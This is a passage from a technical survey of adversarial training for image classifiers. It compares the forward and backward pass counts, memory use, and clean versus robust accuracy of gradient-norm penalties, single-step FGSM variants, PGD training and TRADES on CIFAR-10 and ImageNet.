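By this rule, each input gradient inside a penalty takes 2 passes to compute and 3 to differentiate. The rule gives these counts for other methods:

- CURE compares the gradients at the clean image and at a moved image, so it takes 10 passes, as many as PGD-4 training.
- An exact Jacobian penalty needs a separate gradient for each of the C class outputs. It takes 3C + 2 passes, which is 32 on CIFAR-10 and 3,002 on ImageNet.
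- The local-linearity penalty LLR takes 2K + 7 passes with K search steps, so 11 with the two steps that Qin and colleagues used on ImageNet at 4/255.
- FGSM training with GradAlign takes 12. The penalty needs two input gradients, one of which also serves the attack, and training on the attacked image takes 2 more.

Random projections reduce the Jacobian count to 5. Draw a vector v with one random entry per class, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute the gradient of the single number v·z, where z is the list of logits. This gradient is vᵀJ, and because the entries of v are independent,

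E‖vᵀJ‖² = Σc Σᵢ (∂z_c/∂xᵢ)² = ‖J‖²F

One gradient therefore estimates the whole penalty, regardless of the number of classes. The estimate is noisy for any one image, but training averages it over many images.

Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty also takes 5 passes. A forward and a backward pass at the clean image give the direction d, a forward pass at x + h·d gives the second loss, and the weight update takes a backward pass through each loss. None of these passes differentiates through a gradient. Finlay and Oberman found this about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Since both methods take 5 passes, the difference probably comes from how efficiently their software ran the second-order operations.

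### Counts against measured times

The table compares the counts with training times. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed Swin-B on eight V100 GPUs, and Finlay and Oberman ran their CIFAR-10 networks on a single GTX 1080 Ti. The last two columns give multiples of ordinary training on the same network.

| Network | Training method | Passes | Measured time | Relative passes | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
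| Swin-B | Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 s per batch | 1 | 1 |
| Swin-B | Gradient-norm penalty | 5 | 1.848 s per batch | 2.5 | 2.47 |
| Swin-B | PGD-3 | 8 | 2.943 s per batch | 4 | 3.93 |
| ResNeXt-34 | Ordinary | 2 | 2.06 hours | 1 | 1 |
| ResNeXt-34 | Finite-difference penalty | 5 | 5.15 hours | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| ResNeXt-34 | PGD-7 | 16 | 12.10 hours | 8 | 5.87 |

The pass counts predict the measured times to within 2%, except for PGD-7. An attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, which can save a lot of arithmetic. In a typical layer, the forward pass takes one large multiplication, and the backward pass takes one to carry the gradient back toward the image and one to compute the weight gradient. An attack step therefore takes two multiplications per layer, and an ordinary training step takes three. PGD-7 takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, or 5.7 times ordinary training, close to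 the measured 5.87. The Swin-B times fit the simple pass count better, perhaps because that implementation also computed weight gradients during the attack and discarded them.

The penalty saves less time than the pass count suggests. On ResNeXt-34, training with it took 43% as long as PGD-7 training but used 31% as many passes. Timings also vary between runs. PGD-7 training took 10.82 hours at 2/255 and 12.10 hours at 8/255, with the same number of passes.

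Data loading can shrink the difference in training time. On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman's ResNet-50 took 20.30 hours with ordinary training and 33.87 hours with the penalty, which is 1.67 times as long instead of the 2.5 times that the counts predict. The two ratios would agree if about 11 of the 20 hours went on work that doesn't depend on the training method, such as reading images from disk. The paper's introduction puts the increase at 50%, but its reported times give 61% to 67%.

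Training times also roughly match the pass counts for more complicated penalties. GradAlign should take three times as long as FGSM, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 15.89 minutes against 5.06, a ratio of 3.1. PGD-30 training should take 5.6 times as long as LLR with two search steps, and Qin and colleagues measured 36 hours against 7, a ratio of 5.1. ELLE is an exception. Its three extra points per image bring the count to 10 passes, 2.5 times that of FGSM, but it took only 1.24 times as long. This may be because small images leave the GPU partly idle, so it can process a larger batch in almost the same time.

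### The memory that double backpropagation needs

In ordinary training, a network stores each layer's output during the forward pass and frees it during the backward pass. Double backpropagation must keep these outputs and the intermediate results of the first backward pass until it has computed the weight gradients through both passes. This roughly doubles the storage for each input gradient in the penalty. PGD training avoids this extra storage because each attack step can free its memory before the next one begins.

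Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured peak GPU memory for about twenty methods on the same ResNet-18 with batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images:

| Training method | Peak memory (GB) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.39 | 1,996 |
| N-FGSM | 1.39 | 1,941 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 1.39 | 7,027 |
| GradAlign with FGSM | 2.01 | 5,612 |
| ELLE with FGSM | 2.50 | 2,943 |

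GradAlign needs 45% more memory than FGSM or PGD training. ELLE needs 80% more, even though it avoids double backpropagation, because it holds three extra copies of the batch. A gradient-norm penalty on clean images should add less memory than GradAlign, because it differentiates one input gradient instead of two.

Half a gigabyte doesn't matter much on a small network, but on a large one the memory may force a smaller batch or more GPUs. The alternative is to discard some layer outputs and recompute them later, which takes extra forward passes and so offsets part of the compute saved. Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks in 2019, but it worked in the Swin-B experiment, which trained a modern transformer on eight GPUs.

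### What the last few points cost

On Swin-B, adding the penalty to ordinary training takes 1.099 more seconds per batch and raises AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 from 0% to 51.58%. Replacing the penalty with PGD-3 training adds almost as much time again (1.095 seconds) but raises accuracy by only 4.54 points, to 56.12%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues write that the second gain is 5.1 points, "or about an 8.8% relative increase", but in their table it is 4.54 points. That is 8.8% of 51.58, so the 5.1 is probably a mistake.

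The next table shows the same calculation for Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. It gives extra time in multiples of one ordinary training run of the same network, so that the two experiments can be compared.

| Network | Change of method | Extra time | Points gained | Points per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Ordinary to penalty | 1.47 | 51.58 | 35 |
| Swin-B | Penalty to PGD-3 | 1.46 | 4.54 | 3.1 |
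| ResNeXt-34 | Ordinary to penalty | 1.50 | 40.25 | 27 |
| ResNeXt-34 | Penalty to PGD-7 | 3.37 | 12.67 | 3.8 |

In both experiments, adversarial training adds 3 to 4 points of robust accuracy for each additional ordinary training run's worth of compute. This rate depends on the perturbation budget. On Swin-B, the same 1.095 seconds of compute add 1.18 points at 2/255 but only 0.42 at 1/255, so the penalty is the more efficient choice if the attacker is weak.

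These rates make the penalty look good because they start from a network with no robustness, where any method looks efficient. Someone who wants the most robust network needs to know whether the penalty could reach 56% using the compute it saves. A heavier penalty didn't reach that accuracy. Another option is to train longer, since Swin-B could train with the penalty for 160 epochs in the number of passes that PGD-3 training uses for 100. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, however, compared the two methods at equal epochs.

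The saving also depends on whether the starting checkpoint's training is counted. Both Swin-B runs began from a network already trained on clean images. If that training took 300 epochs, it used 600 passes per training image, compared with 500 for the penalty run and 800 for the PGD-3 run. Counting it would reduce the saving from 37.5% to 21%. This matters mainly to people who have to train their own checkpoint, for example on private data, because using a public one takes no new compute.

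More attack steps also bring diminishing returns. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD-10 training took 16 more passes than PGD-2 training and raised accuracy under a 50-step attack by 1.61 points. PGD-2 training takes 6 passes, one more than the gradient-norm penalty, so it is closer to the penalty in compute than PGD-7 or PGD-10. At 16/255, however, some PGD-2 runs collapsed.

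### Single-step training without a penalty

FGSM training takes 4 passes but is prone to catastrophic overfitting. Several methods try to prevent this by changing the attack step, which adds almost no compute.

Random-start FGSM adds uniform noise of up to ε to each pixel value, takes a signed gradient step of 1.25ε from there and clips the total perturbation to ε. N-FGSM doubles the maximum noise to 2ε, takes a step of ε and doesn't clip the perturbation, so a pixel value can move by up to 3ε during training.

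Teymourian and colleagues suggest that the noise works by varying the length of the perturbation. They tested a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of different lengths, and accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to resist perturbations of about the length it saw in training, but shorter ones in the same direction still caused errors. Training on many lengths makes this shortcut harder to learn.

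The ℓp-FGSM method, from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, uses no noise. It replaces the ℓ∞ limit on the training attack with an ℓp limit, which gives the step

δ = ε · sign(g) · ( |g| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where g is the input gradient and the power applies to each entry separately. As p grows, this approaches FGSM, which moves every pixel value equally far however small its gradient. At p = 2 it becomes a step along the gradient itself. With p = 16, a pixel value whose gradient is 1,000 times smaller than another's moves 0.63 times as far.

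A lower p prevents the collapse but weakens the attack. If all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, a step with p = 16 moves each pixel value by only 0.61ε. The method chooses p for each image from the participation ratio, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which estimates how many pixel values account for most of the gradient. The ratio ranges from 1, when only one gradient entry is nonzero, to 3,072, when all entries have the same size. It falls sharply when a network collapses, so the method uses a lower p for images with a low ratio.

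The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, averaged over three runs. AutoAttack used the same perturbation budget that each network was trained with.

| Budget | FGSM | Random-start FGSM | N-FGSM | ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72 | 71.47 | 73.14 | 76.14 |
| 4/255 | 61.58 | 54.85 | 59.81 | 62.12 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 35.77 | 41.65 | 42.43 |
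| 12/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.17 | 32.13 |
| 16/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.50 | 25.89 |

At 8/255, ℓp-FGSM leads N-FGSM by 0.78 points, with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.45, so the lead may be noise. The lead at 16/255 is clearer. The random-start method's 35.77% under AutoAttack at 8/255 is doubtful, because the same paper reports 0.00% for that method under a 50-step PGD attack with the same network type and budget. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so the same networks can't produce both results. Clean accuracy also differs between the two results (80.14% against 83.61%), which suggests separate training runs, only one of which collapsed.

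SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step length to the curvature of the loss. Along the signed gradient p = sign(g), a quadratic model of the loss is

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² · pᵀHp

If the loss bends downwards, it peaks at α = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing the Hessian H would take extra passes, but the gradient g′ at the attacked image already contains the information. The weight update runs a backward pass from that image anyway, and extending it by one layer gives g′. SORA keeps a running average v of pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ and sets the maximum step for the next batch to

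α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

If the loss is linear, g′ equals g, v is 1 and the step can reach its ceiling of 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the step starts to shrink when v falls below about 0.68, and at v = 0 it is about 5/255. SORA then draws a random step between 0 and α* for each pixel value. It still takes 4 passes, but its step length comes from an earlier batch and slightly older weights.

On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, so adjusting it had little effect. The adjustment mattered on PathMNIST, a set of 28×28 microscope images of tissue in nine classes. A PreActResNet-18 trained with SORA had 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 74.86% and 1.90% for N-FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA had 57.26% clean and 18.56% robust accuracy, compared with 49.38% and 15.52% for N-FGSM.

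Those comparisons used one setting per method, and the older methods' settings came mostly from work on CIFAR. Teymourian and colleagues then searched for better settings on PathMNIST, but found either none that worked or ones that greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. A method that needs five trial runs to find a stable setting uses more passes in total than a stable method with five times the pass count. The penalties have the same problem, since GradAlign is hard to tune at large perturbation budgets.

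### The same network and recipe for every method

Pan and Yao trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, data augmentation and label smoothing, using three random seeds per method, and measured AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training. This is the cleanest comparison of accuracy and compute for single-step methods, although it doesn't include a penalty on clean images alone. The first four rows of the table come from their runs. The last row comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, which used the same code and settings. Times are multiples of the training time for plain FGSM.

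| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 0.97 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 1.47 |
| GradAlign with FGSM | 79.39 | 47.99 | 2.81 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 3.52 |
| ℓp-FGSM | 82.18 | 46.77 | 1.02 |

GradAlign takes almost three times as long as N-FGSM and gains 0.22 points, well within the variation between runs. PGD training gains 2.72 points over N-FGSM with about three and a half times the compute. Based on the number of passes, ordinary training should take half as long as FGSM, so PGD training gains about half a point for each ordinary training run's worth of extra compute. That is far below the 3 to 4 points that it gained over the penalty.

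NuAT is a single-step method that, much like TRADES, penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It takes 6 passes and comes within 0.4 points of PGD training while taking 42% as long, but it isn't reliable. On CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy was 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with weight averaging. LIET, another single-step method, reached 26.64% on CIFAR-100 in a third of PGD's time and 49.99% on CIFAR-10, so a good single-step method can come close to PGD training on both datasets.

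ℓp-FGSM was slightly ahead of N-FGSM in robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10. In this setting it is one point behind, but its clean accuracy is 3.6 points higher. Adding a noisy start and a term that keeps the outputs consistent raised its robust accuracy to 49.62%, and training took 1.42 times as long as FGSM. Training with the same additions but an ordinary FGSM step collapsed on one of three seeds.

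The gradient-norm penalty compares poorly with these methods on CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with it for 300 epochs and got 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues got 44.81% with N-FGSM on the same type of network, using 4 passes per update instead of the penalty's 5. The training recipes differ, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' PGD baseline was also weak, so a better recipe might raise the penalty's accuracy too. The penalty compares better on ImageNet with a long schedule, where random-start FGSM collapsed on Swin-B and the penalty didn't.

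### Passes and accuracy side by side

The final table collects the results by network. Only rows with the same network, schedule and attack are comparable, and even some of those need care:

- PGD training of small networks on CIFAR-10 ranges from 42.05% to 50.49% under AutoAttack in the table. This spread comes from the recipe, the network and the number of attack steps, and it is larger than most of the gaps between methods.
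- Results under PGD-20, PGD-50 or an untargeted attack are usually higher than they would be under AutoAttack. ℓp-FGSM on ResNet-18 had 51.97% under PGD-50 and 46.77% under AutoAttack.
- The CURE network and the PGD-7 network beside it came from different papers, and CURE fine-tuned an ordinary network for only 20 epochs.
- The ResNeXt-34 and ResNet-152 results come from 1,000 test images, which leaves an uncertainty of about 3 points.
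- The 14 passes for PGD training on ResNet-18 are an estimate from its running time, at 4 passes for FGSM.

The ImageNet budget is 4/255. The budget for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 is 8/255, or 0.031 for TRADES.

| Dataset, network and epochs | Attack | Training method | Passes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Swin-B, 100 | AutoAttack | Ordinary | 2 | 84.19 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B, 100 | AutoAttack | Gradient-norm penalty | 5 | 77.78 | 51.58 |
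| ImageNet, Swin-B, 100 | AutoAttack | PGD-3 | 8 | 77.20 | 56.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with SiLU, 50 | AutoAttack | Gradient-norm penalty | 5 | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with SiLU, 50 | AutoAttack | PGD-3 | 8 | 60.58 | 33.40 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 15 | PGD-50 | N-FGSM | 4 | 47.56 | 26.28 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 15 | PGD-50 | ℓp-FGSM | 4 | 48.42 | 28.35 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Untargeted | LLR, two search steps | 11 | 72.7 | 47.0 |
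| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Untargeted | PGD-30 | 62 | 69.2 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34 | Four attacks | Ordinary | 2 | 95.64 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34 | Four attacks | Finite-difference penalty | 5 | 90.98 | 41.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34 | Four attacks | PGD-7 | 16 | 83.67 | 53.98 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD-20 | CURE | 10 | 83.1 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-7 | 16 | 87.3 | 45.8 |
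| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18, 300 | AutoAttack | Gradient-norm penalty | 5 | 77.74 | 39.60 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18, 300 | AutoAttack | PGD-3 | 8 | 69.81 | 42.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 | AutoAttack | N-FGSM | 4 | 78.59 | 47.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 | AutoAttack | ℓp-FGSM | 4 | 82.18 | 46.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 | AutoAttack | NuAT | 6 | 80.98 | 50.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 | AutoAttack | GradAlign with FGSM | 12 | 79.39 | 47.99 |
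| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 | AutoAttack | PGD with weight averaging | about 14 | 82.36 | 50.49 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 30 | AutoAttack | Random-start FGSM | 4 | 80.14 | 35.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 30 | AutoAttack | N-FGSM | 4 | 74.73 | 41.65 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 30 | AutoAttack | ℓp-FGSM | 4 | 79.81 | 42.43 |
| CIFAR-10, published TRADES model | AutoAttack | TRADES, ten steps | 24 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
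| ImageNet-100, PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | N-FGSM | 4 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| ImageNet-100, PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | SORA | 4 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

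## What do the methods cost in clean accuracy?

The table above gives one clean accuracy and one robust accuracy for each network, but every training method can produce a range of such pairs, depending on a setting in the training procedure. A penalised network may have higher clean accuracy than a PGD-trained one only because its setting is milder. On CIFAR-10, most of the penalties' apparent lead in clean accuracy disappears once the comparison accounts for this.

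### One dial per method

The penalty weight λ in sensitivity penalties and β in TRADES control the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 11.7 points. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points and nearly doubled robust accuracy.

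In plain adversarial training, the training budget controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and it doesn't have to equal the test budget. Raising it beyond the test budget adds little robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports this on CIFAR-10 for ReBAT, a refined form of adversarial training. Raising ReBAT's training budget to 10/255 partway through training lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, while AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

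Some researchers merge the two accuracies into one score. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, ranks methods by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. The mean weights the two equally, and it still depends on the setting that trades one for the other. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, trained TRADES with three values of β, and the means of the two accuracies are 66.2 at β = 3, 66.9 at β = 6 and 66.1 at β = 9. That spread is larger than the 0.41-point lead over ReBAT that *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports for its method.

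### A comparison at matched clean accuracy

If one network has higher clean and robust accuracy, the ranking is clear. Otherwise, a fair comparison needs at least two settings, for one of the methods, of the parameter that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, with a straight line drawn between the two results. A classifier can reach any point on this line without further training by choosing between the two networks at random for each image. Its clean and robust accuracies are then weighted averages of the two networks' accuracies, even if the attacker sees which network it picked. A network trained at an intermediate setting may do better.

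Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results allow this calculation, because they trained PGD-7 networks at two budgets:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.64 | 1.06 |
| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 93.83 | 46.10 |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 83.67 | 53.98 |
| Gradient-norm penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 41.31 |

The random classifier matches the penalty's clean accuracy when it uses the 8/255 network for a share (93.83 − 90.98) / (93.83 − 83.67) = 0.28 of the images. Its robust accuracy is then 0.72 × 46.10 + 0.28 × 53.98 = 48.3%, 7.0 points above the penalty's. The 8/255 network alone has a robust accuracy 12.67 points above the penalty's, but its clean accuracy is 7.31 points lower.

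A mixture of the undefended network and the 2/255 network reaches 41.31% robust accuracy with 94.0% clean accuracy. At equal robust accuracy, the penalty therefore has about 3 points less clean accuracy than adversarial training, rather than 7 points more.

Comparing whole curves of clean and robust accuracy gives a fuller picture than comparing two points. *MemLoss* (2025) does this with its method and TRADES, varying β between 1.5 and 4 and comparing robustness at similar clean accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared whole curves when they found a near-tie at a small budget. On Swin-B, interpolating between two penalty weights to match the PGD-3 network's clean accuracy of 77.20% puts the penalty about 4.2 points behind in robust accuracy, instead of 4.54.

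### Several methods on the same data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy. They first measured the distance between images of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, or about 54/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't turn one image into the other, or even change both into the same image.

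They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever all classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the image to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. For an image of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so y still has the lowest score.

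This construction requires knowing where all members of each class lie, which can't be determined from a training set. Yang and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on the test images, and it reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy. Networks can therefore represent such a classifier, but this is no evidence that they can learn it from training images alone.

For their main comparison, they trained a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10 with each method. They attacked each network at 0.031 (about 8/255) with PGD-10 and with a multi-targeted attack that takes 20 steps for each wrong class. To measure local smoothness, they used a PGD-like method to search for the perturbation of each test image that maximises the change in the network's outputs (in ℓ1 norm) divided by the size of the perturbation (in ℓ∞ norm). The smoothness constant is the average of these ratios, so a lower value means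 a smoother network.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Multi-targeted | Smoothness constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 425.71 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 80.74 | 21.32 | 19.15 | 28.53 |
| Local-linearity penalty | 91.44 | 22.05 | 14.58 | 94.68 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 42.11 | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 42.22 | 28.01 |
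| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 44.53 | 22.42 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 46.05 | 13.05 |

The gradient-norm penalty had lower clean and robust accuracy than every adversarially trained network. The local-linearity penalty had 6 to 8 points more clean accuracy than those networks. But choosing at random between the undefended network and TRADES at β = 3 would give the same clean accuracy and 12.8% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, only 1.8 points below the penalty. TRADES with a very low β is a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with TRADES at β = 0.1, had 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% under PGD-20. The local-linearity network was larger and had nearly the same clean accuracy, but it had only 22.05% under PGD-10, a weaker attack.

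Results on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are more favourable to the local-linearity penalty. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine, and Yang and colleagues shrank its images to 64×64 pixels. The perturbation budget was 0.031 on SVHN and 0.005 (about 1.3/255) on Restricted ImageNet. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the multi-targeted attack.

| Training method | SVHN clean | SVHN robust | SVHN smoothness | Restricted ImageNet clean | Restricted ImageNet robust | Restricted ImageNet smoothness |
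|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.85 | 1.06 | 149.8 | 93.47 | 4.21 | 32,229 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 87.80 | 14.59 | 40.8 | 88.51 | 60.61 | 887 |
| Local-linearity penalty | 95.48 | 20.95 | 61.6 | 93.44 | 50.21 | 4,796 |
| PGD adversarial training | 92.45 | 49.47 | 13.0 | 90.33 | 81.91 | 288 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 92.45 | 46.40 | 18.8 | 92.27 | 79.46 | 2,145 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 91.85 | 49.41 | 10.2 | 90.75 | 82.00 | 397 |
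| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83 | 52.82 | 5.2 | 88.92 | 81.90 | 201 |

On Restricted ImageNet, the local-linearity penalty added 46 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 0.03 points. A random mixture of the undefended network and TRADES at β = 1 with the same clean accuracy would have only about 6% robust accuracy. Among the settings that Yang and colleagues tried, the penalty therefore has an advantage for someone who can give up almost no clean accuracy. They didn't train TRADES with β below 1 or use a smaller training budget, and either might match the penalty. Switching from the penalty to TRADES at β = 1 lowers clean accuracy by another 1.17 points and adds 29 points of robust accuracy.

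Clean accuracy on MNIST is usually near its maximum, but on Yang and colleagues' smaller MNIST network, TRADES at β = 6 lowered it from 99.20% to 97.54%. TRADES was also less robust at β = 6 than at β = 3, so setting β too high can reduce both clean and robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend to be smooth, and that the two penalties don't smooth the network enough. Their gradient-norm results don't fit this conclusion well. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network is about as smooth as TRADES at β = 1 but has less than half its robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, it is smoother than TRADES at β = 1 but 19 points less robust. The proof above requires both smoothness and a wide gap between the class scores, and the constant doesn't measure the gap. The penalised network may have become smooth partly by shrinking its gaps.

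### How far to trust the 2020 comparison

Yang and colleagues didn't try to get the best performance from any method, and they ran each experiment once. Their gradient-norm penalty used the squared ℓ2 norm, although the attacks were ℓ∞. Finlay and Oberman's own ℓ2 network had 79.69% clean accuracy, close to the 80.74% here, but their ℓ∞ version had much better clean and robust accuracy. The local-linearity penalty was a reimplementation, and its 14.58% robust accuracy is far below the 52.81% that Qin and colleagues measured under their own multi-targeted attack. Ma and colleagues couldn't reproduce Qin and colleagues' result either.

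The adversarially trained baselines were weak too. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 50 points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images, a sign of severe overfitting. Yang and colleagues used no weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting. When they added dropout, which switches off random units during training, TRADES at β = 6 improved from 84.46% to 84.69% on clean images and from 46.05% to 49.72% under the multi-targeted attack. Better training settings can therefore improve clean and robust accuracy together. Yang and colleagues didn't add dropout to the two penalties.

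The proof suggests that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable, but later work hasn't eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds that the robust ones have substantially lower clean accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the robust networks it covers have clean accuracies of 82% to 94% and AutoAttack accuracies of 27% to 64%.

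### Stronger baselines under AutoAttack

Recent experiments by Ye and colleagues give better reference points for PGD training and TRADES. They trained a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with several random seeds. They also tested adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains on attacked images while shifting the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives means and standard deviations at 8/255.

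| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.00 ± 0.47 | 53.41 ± 0.28 | 49.12 ± 0.21 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94 ± 1.84 | 50.23 ± 0.39 | 47.51 ± 0.33 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21 ± 0.67 | 52.33 ± 0.38 | 49.53 ± 0.05 |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40 ± 0.30 | 53.12 ± 0.23 | 49.88 ± 0.16 |
| AWP | 82.62 ± 0.34 | 56.48 ± 0.22 | 51.07 ± 0.11 |

Increasing β in TRADES from 3 to 6 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.02 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.73 points, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. Increasing it from 6 to 9 raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.35 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.81. PGD training has slightly higher accuracy than TRADES at β = 9 under PGD-20 but lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

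*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for TRADES at a low β of 1. On a ResNet-18, TRADES had 87.88% clean accuracy and 40.32% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.32% and 44.37% for PGD training. On a WideResNet-32-10, TRADES and PGD training had almost the same clean accuracy (87.20% and 87.32%), but TRADES was 3.70 points ahead under AutoAttack. The same β can therefore give quite different trade-offs on different networks.

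More careful tuning raises these figures further. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) lists 84.33% clean accuracy and 55.19% AutoAttack accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the TRADES recipe of Gowal and colleagues, but does not state the value of β.

### What is left of the penalties' lead

The gradient-norm penalty's clean-accuracy advantage on CIFAR-10 disappears against these baselines. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, trained with the penalty, had 7.9 points more clean accuracy than their PGD-3 baseline. But Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 at β = 1, trained with a different recipe, has 10.1 points more clean accuracy than the penalised network and nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack.

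On ResNet-18, CURE's clean accuracy was 1.8 points above its PGD baseline's, but this lead too disappears against Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18, which is 3.1 points more accurate than CURE on clean images. Their network is also 8.1 points more robust, even though CURE was tested with PGD-20 rather than the stronger AutoAttack. On WideResNet-28-10, the tuned TRADES network beats CURE on both measures.

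On ImageNet, the penalised ResNet-50 with SiLU had clean accuracy 1.26 points higher than its own PGD-3 baseline, but 2.15 points lower than the public PGD-trained ResNet-50, which is also more robust. The Swin-B result is more convincing because its baseline is strong. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained that baseline at only one perturbation budget, and no penalty weight they tried reached its robust accuracy. A Swin-B trained with PGD-3 at a budget below 4/255 would probably have higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so it could be compared with the penalised model at equal robustness.

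Qin and colleagues' local-linearity penalty is the strongest case for a clean-accuracy advantage. It beat PGD training on both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 4/255, but not on ImageNet at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 1.83 points lower than that of TRADES and its robust accuracy was 2.28 points higher, but the comparison includes only one TRADES network. Ye and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6 and gained about 2 points of robust accuracy while losing less than 1 point of clean accuracy, so a higher β might have closed most of the gap in robust accuracy.

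Jacobian penalties have the least evidence. None of the main studies gives PGD results at more than one training budget. Liu and colleagues report 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but no reliable robust accuracy, so their result can't be compared with another method's at equal robustness.

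## Why do sensitivity penalties rarely appear near the top of leaderboards?

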